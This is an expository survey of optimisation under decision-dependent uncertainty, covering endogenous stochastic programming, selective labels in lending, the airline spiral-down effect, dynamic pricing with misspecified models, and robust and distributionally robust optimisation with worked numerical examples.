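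The oil field in the test-well example shows how this works. Weighted by its probability, building a platform gains $40 million in the good scenario and loses $30 million in the poor one. An owner who could decide separately in each scenario would build only in the good one, so no plan without a test well can earn more than $40 million. Suppose the owner must pay $35 million to build in the good scenario but receives $35 million for building in the poor one. These amounts cancel for any plan that does the same in both scenarios. But an owner who could decide separately would now gain only $5 million from building in each scenario, so the upper limit falls to $10 million. Building without a test earns exactly $10 million, so no other plan without a test is better.

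In *A Lagrangean Duality based Branch and Bound for Solving Linear Stochastic Programs*, Goel and Grossmann (2005) put prices of this kind on the constraints that always apply and at first leave out the conditional ones. Their algorithm adjusts the prices to make the limit as tight as possible, and a rule of thumb suited to the problem turns the separate plans into one that the company could carry out. If the value of this plan does not match the limit, the algorithm splits the problem in two. For example, one part may cover plans that leave two scenarios indistinguishable at a certain date, and the other part plans that do not. The algorithm then restores the missing constraints in the first part.

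They tested the algorithm on the production problem of Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff, with four to seven sizes of a product and with both demand and costs uncertain. The table compares it with CPLEX, which was allowed ten times as much running time. The gap is the difference between the cost of the best plan found and the lower bound on cost.

| Scenarios | Time for Goel and Grossmann's algorithm | Its gap | Gap for CPLEX after ten times as long |
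|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 502 s | 0.010% | 0.025% |
| 27 | 430 s | 0.010% | 0.157% |
| 32 | 11,546 s | 0.065% | 0.332% |
| 64 | 13,507 s | 0.038% | 0.237% |

CPLEX's plans were never more than 0.07% more expensive than the new algorithm's, so the new algorithm's main advantage was that it proved more quickly that little improvement was possible.

For the gas fields, Goel and Grossmann had used an approximation in 2004. Christian and colleagues explain that it fixes the investments in uncertain fields in advance, whatever the company learns in the meantime. This excludes plans such as developing B only if A is small, but makes the problem much easier. On a small example, the approximation found the optimal plan in less than a tenth of the time the full model needed. For problems with up to 165,000 yes-or-no variables, it found good plans within a few hours, with a significantly higher expected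 net present value than plans from a deterministic model. According to Christian and colleagues, a branch-and-bound algorithm that Goel and colleagues published in 2006 improved significantly on the approximation's plans.

An example from Li and Grossmann shows how such a plan can differ from a standard one. A plant needs an intermediate chemical, which it can buy or make with a new process. The process will yield either 80% or 90%, and the plant can find out which only by installing it. A planner who assumed the average of 85% would install a capacity of 12.38. The stochastic plan is to install 11.70, which is just enough if the yield is 90%. In that case, the plant expands the process later to meet higher demand. If the yield is 80%, it buys the missing chemical and never expands the process.

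### Discoveries that come in stages

In these models, drilling a field or installing a process removes the uncertainty at once, but a clinical trial may remove only part of it. In 2008, Colvin and Maravelias modelled the scheduling of trials for several new drugs, with one uncertain outcome per drug. If a drug needs three trials, it can fail the first, second or third, or pass them all. Passing the first trial rules out only one of these four outcomes. The company learns the outcome only when the drug fails a trial or passes the last one.

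Ten drugs with four outcomes each give 1,048,576 scenarios. Colvin and Maravelias noticed that few of the conditional constraints affect the solution, so their algorithm omits many of them and adds those that a provisional plan violates. Boland and colleagues tried a similar approach to planning an open-pit mine but found that it did not help. In 2015 Christian and Cremaschi instead solved a series of small problems, each choosing trials based on the results so far. For problems with more than a million scenarios, the value of their plans was within 4.66% of an upper limit that Zeng and Cremaschi later calculated.

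The amount a planner spends can also determine how much the planner learns. In Solak's 2007 model of aviation research, investing more in a project resolves more of the uncertainty about it. Artstein and Wets had considered a newspaper seller who can pay for a poll of customers, and they allowed for errors in the poll. In 2009 Tarhan and colleagues planned the development of an oil field whose initial maximum flow becomes clear only gradually. Their plans were up to 22% better than plans based on expected values, although the solver took a long time to find them.

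Most of these planners also face uncertainty that resolves whatever they decide, such as the future price of oil. Apap (2017), in *Models and Computational Strategies for Multistage Stochastic Programming*, combined both kinds in one scenario tree. Two fields with two possible sizes each and eight possible paths for the oil price would give 32 scenarios. Apap and Grossmann's heuristic first solves smaller problems in which only the field sizes are uncertain. It uses their solutions to fix the yes-or-no investment decisions, then solves the full model for the remaining decisions. The company can carry out the resulting plan, but it may not be the best one.

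### Loans that a lender refused

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only by granting the loan. Machine-learning researchers use the term *selective labels* for outcomes that a decision-maker observes only for chosen cases. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that in a sample of 390,644 applications from 2012, the online lender LendingClub granted 53,367 loans, and 16% of the borrowers defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. The default rate for the whole sample would have been 2% if they had all repaid and 89% if they had all defaulted. LendingClub granted no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that when a bank tests a model on its own records, it measures the model's error only for the people the bank accepted.

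Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on accepted applicants can lead as far from the right model as the range of permitted models allows, even when the lender's decisions don't affect who would repay. In their example, every applicant would repay. One tenth have a feature x = 1, and the rest have x = −1. The model gives an applicant a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ lies between 0 and some maximum, say 5. The lender accepts anyone whose probability is at least 50%.

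This model cannot give both groups a high probability of repaying. With complete data, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives everyone 50%. But at any higher θ, the lender accepts only the group with x = 1. Everyone in that group repays, so retraining raises θ to 5. The model then gives this group a 99.3% chance of repaying and the other nine tenths of applicants a 0.7% chance. The lender no longer lends to those applicants, so it never discovers the error. A lender that started at θ = 0 would accept everyone and have no reason to change θ. A more flexible model could avoid this conflict between the groups, but the lender would still have no data on the people it refused.

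Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a limit on how much repayment rates can differ between similar applicants. Suppose 60% of one kind of accepted applicant repay, and the limit is 15 percentage points per unit of difference. Refused applicants one unit away must then have a repayment rate between 45% and 75%, and the lender trains its model against an approximation of the worst case in that range. In a lending simulation, this limit narrowed the range for refused applicants to about 8 points on average. The resulting models came closer than those from competing methods to the stable point that retraining with complete data would reach. However, a lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn the right limit from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group accepted at random, and such loans, like a test well, are worth making partly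 for the information they provide.

Lending differs from gas drilling because a refused applicant has no loan to repay, whereas a gas field has a size even if nobody drills it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that exist only after acceptance. The gas company also knows the odds for every field at the start and can calculate in advance what drilling would be worth, while the lender has to estimate the odds, and ordinary retraining does not account for the value of information. Lending can also change the odds. In the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a favourable prediction raises the credit scores of applicants who are likely to repay and lowers the scores of those who are not, so the population is different for the next model.

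## Estimating from data that past decisions produced, 2001–2015

An airline's sales records, like a lender's records of repayment, depend on what it chose to offer. A passenger who would have paid the full fare will usually take a discount ticket if one is on sale, and the airline then records a discount sale. It uses these records to decide how many discount tickets to offer on the next flight.

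Airlines developed this practice, *revenue management*, after the United States deregulated the industry in the late 1970s. In *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior*, Talluri and van Ryzin (2001) report that it often raises revenue by 2–8% compared with manual controls or no controls. But most of the methods assume that demand for full-fare tickets does not depend on whether cheaper ones are available.

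### Seats held back for the full fare

The airline's decision is the *protection level* x, the number of seats it reserves for full-fare passengers. It sells discount tickets until x seats remain, then closes the discount fare. Littlewood's rule, published in 1972, compares a certain sale with a possible one. A seat sold at a discount brings in f₂. The same seat, held back as the last of x protected seats, brings in the full fare f₁ if at least x full-fare passengers turn up. The airline should hold it back as long as

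f₁ × P(full-fare demand ≥ x) > f₂.

With a full fare of f₁ = 1 and a discount fare of f₂ = 0.7, the airline protects the number of seats that full-fare demand has a 70% chance of filling. This number is the 30th percentile of full-fare demand or, in general, its quantile at γ = 1 − f₂/f₁.

The rule is right if every passenger wants only one kind of ticket and the discount passengers all book first. In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) studied what happens when some passengers are flexible, meaning they will pay the full fare but prefer the discount if it is available.

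In their example, a plane has 100 seats. On average, 50 passengers who want only a discount ticket arrive first, followed by 50 flexible passengers and then 50 who want only a full-fare ticket. The airline's model has the right total but no flexible passengers. It has 75 discount passengers followed by 75 full-fare ones, so Littlewood's rule gives a protection level of 70. The best level is 95, because flexible passengers pay the full fare once the discount closes, and full-fare demand then averages 100. By a rough calculation, expected revenue is about 96 at the best level and 91 at the airline's, so the wrong model costs the airline about 6%.

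The loss becomes much larger if the airline keeps updating the model. After each flight, it adds the number of full-fare tickets sold to its records, re-estimates the distribution of full-fare demand, and applies Littlewood's rule to set the level for the next flight. Sales on each flight come from P_x, where x is that flight's level, but the airline treats all its records as draws from one fixed distribution.

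Kleywegt and colleagues simulated this loop ten times over 2,000 flights, starting from a level of 100 and updating it by stochastic approximation. The level fell towards 0, the worst possible value. At that level the airline sells almost every seat at a discount and earns about 70, more than a quarter below the best revenue.

The level falls because full-fare sales can hardly ever exceed x in this example. Most of the first hundred passengers will take a discount ticket if they can, so the 100 − x discount seats sell out and only x seats are left at full fare. The airline can therefore learn from its sales that it protected too many seats, but not that it protected too few. The usual stochastic approximation rule for finding a quantile lowers the level when full-fare sales are at most x and raises it otherwise, so here it lowers the level after almost every flight.

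Andrew Boyd and colleagues had demonstrated this *spiral-down effect* by simulation in 2001, and some practitioners already knew about it. In the full paper of the same title, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) gave conditions under which it occurs.

### Which way the level moves

Airlines often correct their records for customers they turned away after the plane was full, but this does not necessarily stop the spiral. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) adapts an example from the 2006 paper in which the airline counts every customer. A plane has 60 seats, and exactly 50 flexible customers want to fly. The fares are 400 and 100, so the airline protects the 75th percentile of past full-fare demand. It starts by protecting all 60 seats, which is the best level.

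| Flights | Seats protected | Full-fare sales | Discount sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| From 1,025 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Until the protection level reaches 0, ten seats stay empty on every flight, so full-fare sales are ten below the level. The level drops once this lower figure makes up three quarters of the records, so each drop comes after four times as many flights as the one before. Most of the revenue loss comes early, and on a daily flight revenue would be down by 30% within the first week.

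The general result for this case depends on how the number of customers compares with the number of seats. If there are fewer customers than seats, the level falls to 0 after a finite number of flights. If the numbers are equal, the level stays where it started. If there are more customers than seats, and the airline counts the ones it turns away, the level rises until it protects the whole plane, which is the best decision even though the model is as wrong as in the other two cases.

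For random demand, Cooper and colleagues considered forecasting methods that are good in the sense that, if the distribution of the observed data settles down, the forecast converges to it. In one of their cases, which Eijken sets out, the full-fare demand that the airline observes is normal with a known standard deviation σ and a mean equal to the current protection level. The airline estimates the mean by averaging all past observations. Littlewood's rule then adds σz_γ to this average, where z_γ is the γ-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The expected change in the level after flight k is

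E[x_k − x_{k−1} | past flights] = σz_γ/k.

The changes get smaller, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the discount fare is more than half the full fare, z_γ is negative and the level falls without limit with probability one (in practice, to 0). If the discount fare is less than half, the level rises without limit. If it is exactly half, the level settles at a random value. With fares of 1 and 0.7 and σ = 10, the level is expected to fall by about 27 seats over the first 100 flights and by another 12 over the next 900.

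Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the normal distribution is unrealistic here, but note that forecasters have often used it. The direction of the spiral depends on which distribution is assumed. If observed demand is exponential, again with a mean equal to the protection level, the level goes to 0 whenever the full fare is less than e ≈ 2.72 times the discount fare. An airline whose full fare was 2.5 times its discount fare would therefore see the level rise if observed demand were normal and fall if it were exponential.

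Lee, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2012), in *Newsvendor-type models with decision-dependent uncertainty*, studied problems in which the best decision under the decision-maker's model is a quantile of the estimated distribution. The standard example is a newsvendor who orders stock before knowing demand. They gave conditions under which repeated estimating and ordering converges, and showed that the model can then appear consistent with the data even when the decision is arbitrarily bad.

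Suppose a newsagent buys a magazine for $6 and sells it for $10. If the distribution of demand were fixed, the best order would be its 40th percentile. But a bigger pile attracts more buyers, so when the order is x, demand is equally likely to be anywhere within 10 copies of 10 + 0.8x. A newsagent who ignores this effect will settle at 40 copies. Demand is then between 32 and 52, its 40th percentile is 40, and the average profit is $144, as the newsagent's model predicts.

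This is a stable point, like 4/3 in the display example. But for large orders, each extra copy costs $6 and raises sales by 0.8 copies, which brings in $8. If demand kept responding this way, a newsagent with room for 200 copies could make $500, and one with room for 1,000 could make $2,100. Sales records from orders of about 40 copies contain almost no evidence of this.

### A wrong model that finds the right price

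A seller with a wrong model can still do well. In *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, Besbes and Zeevi (2012) considered a seller who sets a price x for a single product. Expected demand is an unknown decreasing curve λ(x), but the seller assumes it is a straight line, α − βx. In each stage, the seller charges one price for a number of periods, then a slightly different price for equally many, and fits a line to the sales. The next stage starts from α/(2β), the price that would maximise revenue if the fitted line were correct.

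Suppose the true curve is λ(x) = e^(−x/2), for which the best price is 2, and the seller starts at 4. If there is no noise and the two prices are very close, the fitted line is the tangent to the curve at 4. The best price for this line is 3. The tangent at 3 gives a price of 2.5, the next gives 2.25, and the prices continue towards 2.

The line is badly wrong about distant prices, but it has the right height and slope at the current one. The derivative of revenue, λ(x) + xλ′(x), depends only on these two numbers. Each stage therefore moves the price in the direction that increases true revenue:

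next x = x + [λ(x) + xλ′(x)] / (−2λ′(x)).

The price can stop moving only where the derivative of true revenue is zero.

Besbes and Zeevi proved that the price converges in probability to the best one if demand meets two conditions. Very large random shocks must be rare, and λ|λ″|/(2λ′²) must be below 1 at every permitted price, which keeps the steps from overshooting too far. Exponential demand curves always satisfy the second condition. The gap between the two test prices must also shrink to zero, and the stages must lengthen fast enough for the seller to measure the slope accurately despite the noise. With a suitable schedule, regret after T periods is at most a constant times √T(log T)².

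In simulations with 500 random demand curves of each type, the seller earned 80% to 97% of the best possible revenue over 1,000 periods when the true curve was exponential or logistic, and 87% to 95% when it was a straight line, as the seller's model assumed. This share depended more on the amount of noise and the size of the price tests than on whether the model was right.

The pricing model succeeds because it has a parameter for the effect of the decision on demand and the seller measures that effect near the current price. This supplies the missing part of the gradient. The airline's model has no such parameter, so even if the airline deliberately varied its protection level, it would pool all the results into a single distribution and learn nothing about how that level affects demand.

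The pricing method fails in a similar way if the seller fixes one parameter in advance. In the exponential example, a seller might know that demand at a price of zero is 1 and estimate only the slope of a line through that point. The price then settles at 1.39, where the line and the true demand curve both give a demand of 0.5, and the seller earns about 6% less than the maximum revenue. Besbes and Zeevi describe this as a form of spiral-down. They also found the price can oscillate for ever when customers are more price-sensitive. A seller who sees this might conclude that the market keeps changing, but the price moves only because the model does not fit.

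Old data can also bias the estimates. Besbes and Zeevi's theorem requires the seller to discard data from earlier stages. When they simulated the exponential example using all past data and a starting price of 4.5, the most common price after 10,000 periods was 2.75, which earns about 5% less than the best price. Early sales at high prices had permanently tilted the fitted line. Discarding the early data removed this bias but made the estimates noisier.

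These results assume that demand depends only on the price and random shocks. *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, by Nambiar, Wang and Simchi-Levi, covers demand that also depends on other features, such as economic conditions. If the seller's model gets the effect of these features wrong, its estimates may stay biased however much data the seller collects. For example, a shop that raises its prices every December but underestimates how much Christmas increases demand may conclude that customers hardly mind high prices.

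### Modelling what passengers choose

An airline can add the missing dependence to its model by estimating how passengers choose between fares. In Talluri and van Ryzin's model, the probability that a customer buys a given ticket depends on the whole set of fares on offer. Their example has three fares with different restrictions. The table shows the three sets of fares that the best policy uses.

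| Fares on offer | Buys at $800 | Buys at $500 | Buys at $450 | Average revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 30% | – | – | $240 |
| $800 and $450 | 30% | – | 50% | $465 |
| All three | 10% | 40% | 50% | $505 |

In this example, adding the $450 fare does not reduce sales of the $800 fare, but adding the $500 fare cuts them by two thirds. Offering all three fares brings in the most revenue per customer but also uses the most seats. If selling a seat now means giving up an expected v dollars from a later sale, the airline should offer the set of fares with the highest average revenue per customer minus v times the probability of a sale. The best choice is all three fares when v is below $200, the $800 and $450 fares when v is between $200 and $450, and only the $800 fare when v is above $450.

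As seats become scarcer, the airline should therefore close the $500 fare before the $450 one. Protection levels cannot do this, because they always close the cheapest fare first. Talluri and van Ryzin proved that this order is optimal in some models, including the multinomial logit model, in which choices follow Luce's axiom.

Airlines often have no record of people who looked at the fares and bought nothing, so they cannot tell whether a customer came in a period without a sale. Talluri and van Ryzin estimate the probabilities with the *expectation-maximisation* method. It starts from a guess at the parameters, uses that guess to calculate how likely each period without a sale is to have had a customer, re-estimates the parameters, and repeats. They give no bound on regret, so their results do not show how much an airline loses while it is learning the probabilities.

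A choice model also cannot make up for missing data. An airline that has spiralled down to a protection level of 0 always has discount tickets on sale, so it has no recent evidence of what flexible passengers do when those tickets are unavailable. Approximate corrections may not be enough either. Eijken simulated a standard method, extended to allow for passengers who move up to a higher fare, and found that it weakened the spiral but did not eliminate it.

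### How much to experiment

Even a seller whose model has the right form can settle on the wrong price. Suppose expected demand at price x is 10 − x, so that the best price is 5 and brings in 25, but the seller's current estimate is 12 − 1.5x, which makes 4 look like the best price. At a price of 4, predicted sales are 6 and actual sales also average 6. As long as the seller keeps charging 4, more data will not reveal the error, and the seller loses 4% of revenue. For every other wrong price between 0 and 10, there is a false line that would keep the seller there in the same way. Economists call this *incomplete learning*, and Borkar and Varaiya's controllers have the same problem.

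den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, proved that a seller who always charges the best price for the latest estimates may never reach the true best price. They extended Lai and Robbins' proof for iterated least squares to pricing with linear demand and normal noise. The proof shows only that the price can stay at its upper limit for ever, in which case a manager would simply raise the limit. But in their simulations the price could also settle strictly between the limits.

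Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, studied a seller who considers only two possible demand curves and updates the probability of each. If the curves cross at one price, the seller cannot tell from sales at that price which curve is correct. The seller's price converges either to this uninformative price or to the best one, each with positive probability.

The remedy is to vary the price deliberately, which costs revenue. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, calculated the least revenue that any method can lose when demand is linear and both parameters are unknown. A price at a distance d from the best one loses revenue in proportion to d². The information a sale provides about the best price is also proportional to d², because at the best price the seller cannot distinguish the true demand line from others through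 the same point.

If S is the sum of these squared distances over T periods, the average squared error in the price cannot be much smaller than 1/S. Over T periods these errors add up to at least about T/S, so S must be at least about T/S, and therefore at least about √T. No method can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than √T. With 100 times as many customers, the unavoidable total loss is about ten times as large, so the loss per customer is about a tenth as large.

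Den Boer and Zwart's method, *controlled variance pricing*, comes close to this limit. The seller charges the best price for the latest estimates unless it falls within a "taboo interval" around the average of all past prices, in which case the seller has to choose a price outside the interval. The interval shrinks over time. In one version, it covers prices within 0.22 of the average after 100 periods and within 0.07 after 10,000. A wider interval gives better estimates but keeps the price further from the best one. The regret is at most of order T^(1/2+δ) for any δ > 0, and at most of order √T log T in some cases, including linear demand with constant variance.

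Keskin and Zeevi showed that the exact form of the experiments does not matter much. Regret is at most of order √T log T for any method that meets two requirements. After t periods, the squared deviations of past prices from their average must add up to at least a constant times √t, and the squared deviations from the price that currently looks best must add up to no more than another constant times √t. A seller can meet both with small deviations all the time, as in controlled variance pricing, or with occasional tests at two fixed prices, for example 100 tests at each in the first 10,000 periods. Testing in a fixed share of all periods would be too much, because regret would then grow in proportion to T.

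A seller with several products must vary their prices in enough different combinations, because if two prices always rise and fall together, the seller cannot separate their effects. The theory assumes that the demand curve never changes. In a real market it can change, and a seller who has almost stopped experimenting might miss the shift, so it would be safer to keep running some experiments.

Many firms do not experiment at all. Banks, in Keskin and Zeevi's example, could quote a different interest rate to every loan applicant but often keep one rate for long periods. Such a bank knows average demand at its usual rate very accurately and is uncertain only about how demand would respond to a change. Charging any other rate, including the best one, provides information about this response, so the bank can keep learning while it charges close to the best rate. If it knows demand at the usual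 rate exactly, and that rate is not already the best one, the lowest achievable regret grows only in proportion to log T. But the bank still has to make sure it moves away from its usual rate. In Keskin and Zeevi's simulation of this case over a million periods, the regret of a seller who always charged the price that looked best grew in proportion to time, while small forced deviations from the usual price kept the growth logarithmic.

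## Protection against the worst case, 2011–2026

A seller can learn how customers respond to a price because it makes thousands of sales. A planner who has to decide which roads to strengthen against earthquakes has few past disasters to learn from and cannot experiment. *Robust optimisation* does without probabilities. The planner chooses a set U of outcomes to guard against, called the *uncertainty set*, and then looks for the decision whose worst outcome in that set is the least bad:

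minimise over x the maximum of f(x,ω) over all ω in U.

Of the gas company's three possible winters, the worst is the very cold one, with demand of 180 units and a price of $7.50 per unit. The plan with the lowest average cost stores 100 units and costs $1,700 in that winter. The robust plan stores 180 units and costs $1,580 in all three winters. It saves $120 in the worst winter but costs $180 more on average.

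Critics often object that robust optimisation is too cautious. In *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Nohadani and Sharma (2018) trace this objection to Soyster's 1973 formulation, in which every uncertain quantity could take its worst value at the same time. Bertsimas and Sim later used a *budget* to limit how many quantities could take their worst values at once.

A fixed budget protects some decisions more than others. If at most four roads can be delayed, a route of four roads is protected against delays on all of them, but a route of 20 roads is protected against delays on only a fifth. In 2013 and 2014 Poss let the budget depend on the decision. Luo and Mehrotra (2018) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* that the purpose is to give every decision the same relative protection. Short routes can then have a smaller budget,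 which makes the plan less cautious.

### Paying for a smaller set

Spending money can also shrink the uncertainty set. Suppose a builder needs a window for an opening between 90 and 110 cm wide, and each centimetre of error costs $10 to fix. Without a measurement, the best order is 100 cm, which could be off by 10 cm, so the worst-case cost is $100. For $30, the builder can buy a survey that measures the opening to within 2 cm. The worst-case cost is then $50, made up of $30 for the survey and $20 to fix the error.

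This cautious builder should pay up to $80 for the survey. A builder who minimised the average cost and thought all widths equally likely would pay only about $40, because the survey reduces the average error from 5 cm to 1 cm.

The set now depends on the decision, so the problem becomes

minimise over x the maximum of f(x,ω) over all ω in U(x).

Hellemo and colleagues suggested problems of this kind as type 4 in their classification.

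The survey lowers the worst-case cost because the builder orders the window after seeing the result, and because errors in both directions cost money. If the only risk were that a wide opening needs more glass, the survey would raise the worst-case cost, because the opening could still turn out to be 110 cm wide and the builder would also have paid for the survey.

### Hard in general, easier for yes-or-no decisions

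Nohadani and Sharma studied linear problems whose constraints must hold for every ω in

U(x) = {ω : Dω ≤ d + Δx}.

The matrix Δ describes how the decision moves the limits of the set. When Δ is zero, the set is fixed and standard methods solve the problem efficiently. Nohadani and Sharma proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

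Their proof uses a logic puzzle called 3-satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The proof assigns each clause an uncertain number that is at most 1. The planner's decisions set the number's lower limit, which is 1 if they satisfy the clause and less than 1 otherwise. The planner maximises the worst-case sum of these numbers. With m clauses, the planner can guarantee a sum of m only by satisfying every clause, so a fast method for the robust problem would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

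If the decisions that shape the set are all yes-or-no, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program. The standard conversion replaces products of variables using a large constant, which gives loose bounds and makes the program slow to solve. Nohadani and Sharma found a smaller formulation for sets in which each decision lowers the upper limit of one uncertain quantity.

For example, suppose a road can have a delay of up to 10 minutes, or up to 2 minutes if the planner strengthens it. The obvious model limits the delay to 10 − 8x minutes, where x is 1 if the planner strengthens the road and 0 otherwise. The alternative splits the delay into a part of up to 2 minutes, which is always possible, and a part of up to 8 minutes, whose cost the planner can cancel by strengthening the road. The worst-case cost is the same, but the limits no longer depend on x. The worst-case cost also becomes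 a convex function of the decisions, and the program needs about half as many constraints, not counting non-negativity constraints.

In one example, a traveller goes from A to B on a network where one road can become 50% longer, or several roads can share that disruption. The planner can strengthen one road for free, so that its length grows by at most 10%.

| Plan | Route | Normal length | Worst-case length |
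|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest in normal conditions | A–C–B | 95 | 127 |
| Robust, no strengthening | A–E–F–G–H–B | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| Robust, road C–B strengthened | A–E–C–B | 95.3 | 108.1 |

Without the strengthening, the route in the last row could have a length of 127.3, more than either of the others. A planner who chose the route first and then a road to strengthen would therefore miss the best plan.

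Nohadani and Sharma also tested the method on random networks. With up to 300 junctions, their formulation was faster than the standard conversion, and its advantage grew with network size. Their improved version of the standard conversion was slightly faster still. In networks with 30 junctions, strengthening roads lowered the average worst-case cost only when it cost no more than about 4 units per road, on a map 100 units wide.

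They present decision-dependent sets as a reply to the objection about caution, because the planner can pay to improve the worst case instead of accepting it. But when they drew delays at random, the robust plans still had a higher average cost than plans designed to minimise the average, with strengthening allowed in both.

The reply also depends on the decision improving the worst case, as strengthening a road does. Nohadani and Sharma suggest that traffic information could do the same, but a traffic report may confirm that a road is slow. The report would then help only if the traveller could switch routes, and their model fixes the route in advance.

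### Guarding against a set of distributions

A planner may know something about the probabilities without being able to name a single distribution. *Distributionally robust optimisation* uses an *ambiguity set*, which contains every distribution the planner considers possible. Luo and Mehrotra let this set depend on the decision:

minimise over x the maximum of ∫ f(x,ω) P(dω) over all P in A(x).

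The formula is hard to solve because it has a maximum inside a minimum. Linear programming duality turns the inner maximum into a minimum, so the planner can solve for all the variables at once.

Suppose a power company can supply 60 units and pays $10 for each unit it falls short. Demand ω will be 20, 60 or 100 units, so the cost will be $0, $0 or $400. The company knows that mean demand is 60 but does not know the three probabilities. If a straight line s + tω is at least as high as the cost at all three levels of demand, the expected cost can't exceed the line's average height, which is s + 60t for any probabilities with that mean. The line −100 + 5ω gives the lowest such limit, $200. The expected cost reaches this limit when demand is equally likely to be 20 or 100.

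Now suppose a campaign to save energy would reduce mean demand to 52. With x = 1 if the company runs the campaign and x = 0 otherwise, the problem becomes

minimise s + t(60 − 8x) + (cost of the campaign)x

over x, s and t, with s + 20t ≥ 0, s + 60t ≥ 0 and s + 100t ≥ 400.

The campaign lowers the worst expected cost from $200 to $160, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than $40. The objective no longer contains a maximum, but it now contains the product of t and x.

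Luo and Mehrotra carried out this step for five types of ambiguity set.

| What the set limits | Method that removes the inner maximum |
|---|---|
| Averages such as the mean, and the probability of each outcome | Linear duality |
| The mean and covariance together | Conic duality |
| Wasserstein distance from a reference distribution (how much probability has to move, and how far) | Linear duality |
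| φ-divergence (how much probabilities differ in proportion from those of a reference distribution) | Lagrangian duality |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between cumulative probabilities) | Linear duality |

In Luo and Mehrotra's main results, the list of possible outcomes is finite and the same for every decision. All five sets then lead to a problem without an inner maximum, but it is generally not convex because the decision multiplies the new variables. They leave the problem to general-purpose global solvers and report no numerical tests.

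How easy the problem is to solve therefore depends on the form of the decision as well as the choice of set. If x is yes-or-no and t has a known bound, linear constraints can replace the product tx, as they did in the two-bridge example. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a facility location model by Basciftci and colleagues whose ambiguity set limits the moments of demand. That model becomes a mixed-integer linear program without approximation.

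The planner also has to know how the set changes with x. Luo and Mehrotra propose collecting data under several trial decisions and extrapolating to other decisions. The safety of the resulting robust plan depends on how accurate the extrapolation is.

### When the model of the reaction is wrong

Machine-learning researchers have applied the same idea to performative prediction, where a deployed model changes the data on which it is judged. Finding the optimal point requires a model of how people will react, which may be wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) protect against every distribution within a distance r of an assumed P_x, for each x. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a φ-divergence based on the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities.

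In the display example, suppose interest is normal with variance 1 and the shop believes that ε = 1/4. A distance of r = 0.02 allows mean interest to be up to 0.2 below the shop's forecast. The worst-case cost is x²/4 − 0.8x, which is lowest at x = 1.6 instead of 2. The table shows the actual profit if the shop has misjudged ε.

| True ε | Profit at x = 2 | Profit at x = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
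| 0.25 (as assumed) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.35 | 1.40 | 1.22 |

The cautious shop does better if customers respond less than it expected, and worse otherwise. Its protection costs 4% of profit when customers respond as expected.

Xue and Sun prove that if the true reaction is within the set, the actual expected cost is never higher than the worst-case cost that the method calculates. A single extra variable μ is enough to calculate it:

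worst-case cost = minimum over μ > 0 of μ log E[e^(f/μ)] + μr,

where the average E is under the assumed P_x. The exponential gives extra weight to high costs, and a smaller μ gives them more. For a fixed μ, any method for finding the optimal point under the assumed reaction can do the rest of the work.

They tested the method on credit data, with simulated applicants who change some of their features to look less likely to default. In one experiment, the lender assumed that applicants could change only two features, although they might also change seven others. The ordinary optimum did better when this assumption was correct, but the robust version had the lower worst-case loss when the assumption was moderately or badly wrong.

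The result depends on the radius r, since a large r protects against reactions nobody expects. Xue and Sun suggest listing the plausible reactions and choosing the smallest radius that covers all of them at the resulting decision. This limits unnecessary caution, but a reaction missing from the list could still fall outside the set.

### Robust retraining

A lender that retrains its model after each round doesn't need to model how applicants react, but it may have only a small sample of the applicants who have just reacted. Jia and colleagues protect against errors in that sample. In each round, their method builds an ambiguity set around the latest data and chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss over that set, treating the set as fixed until the next round.

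For some losses and ambiguity sets, the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the model's parameters. This is *Tikhonov regularisation*, a standard way to keep a model from fitting a small sample too closely. The penalty also steadies retraining. Let γ measure the curvature of the loss, ρ the extra curvature from the penalty, and β how fast the gradient of the loss can change. Jia and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a robust stable point if

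ε < (γ + ρ)/β.

More robustness therefore allows a stronger reaction. The stable point's loss exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case loss by at most 2ε²L²/(γ + ρ) in the worst case, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

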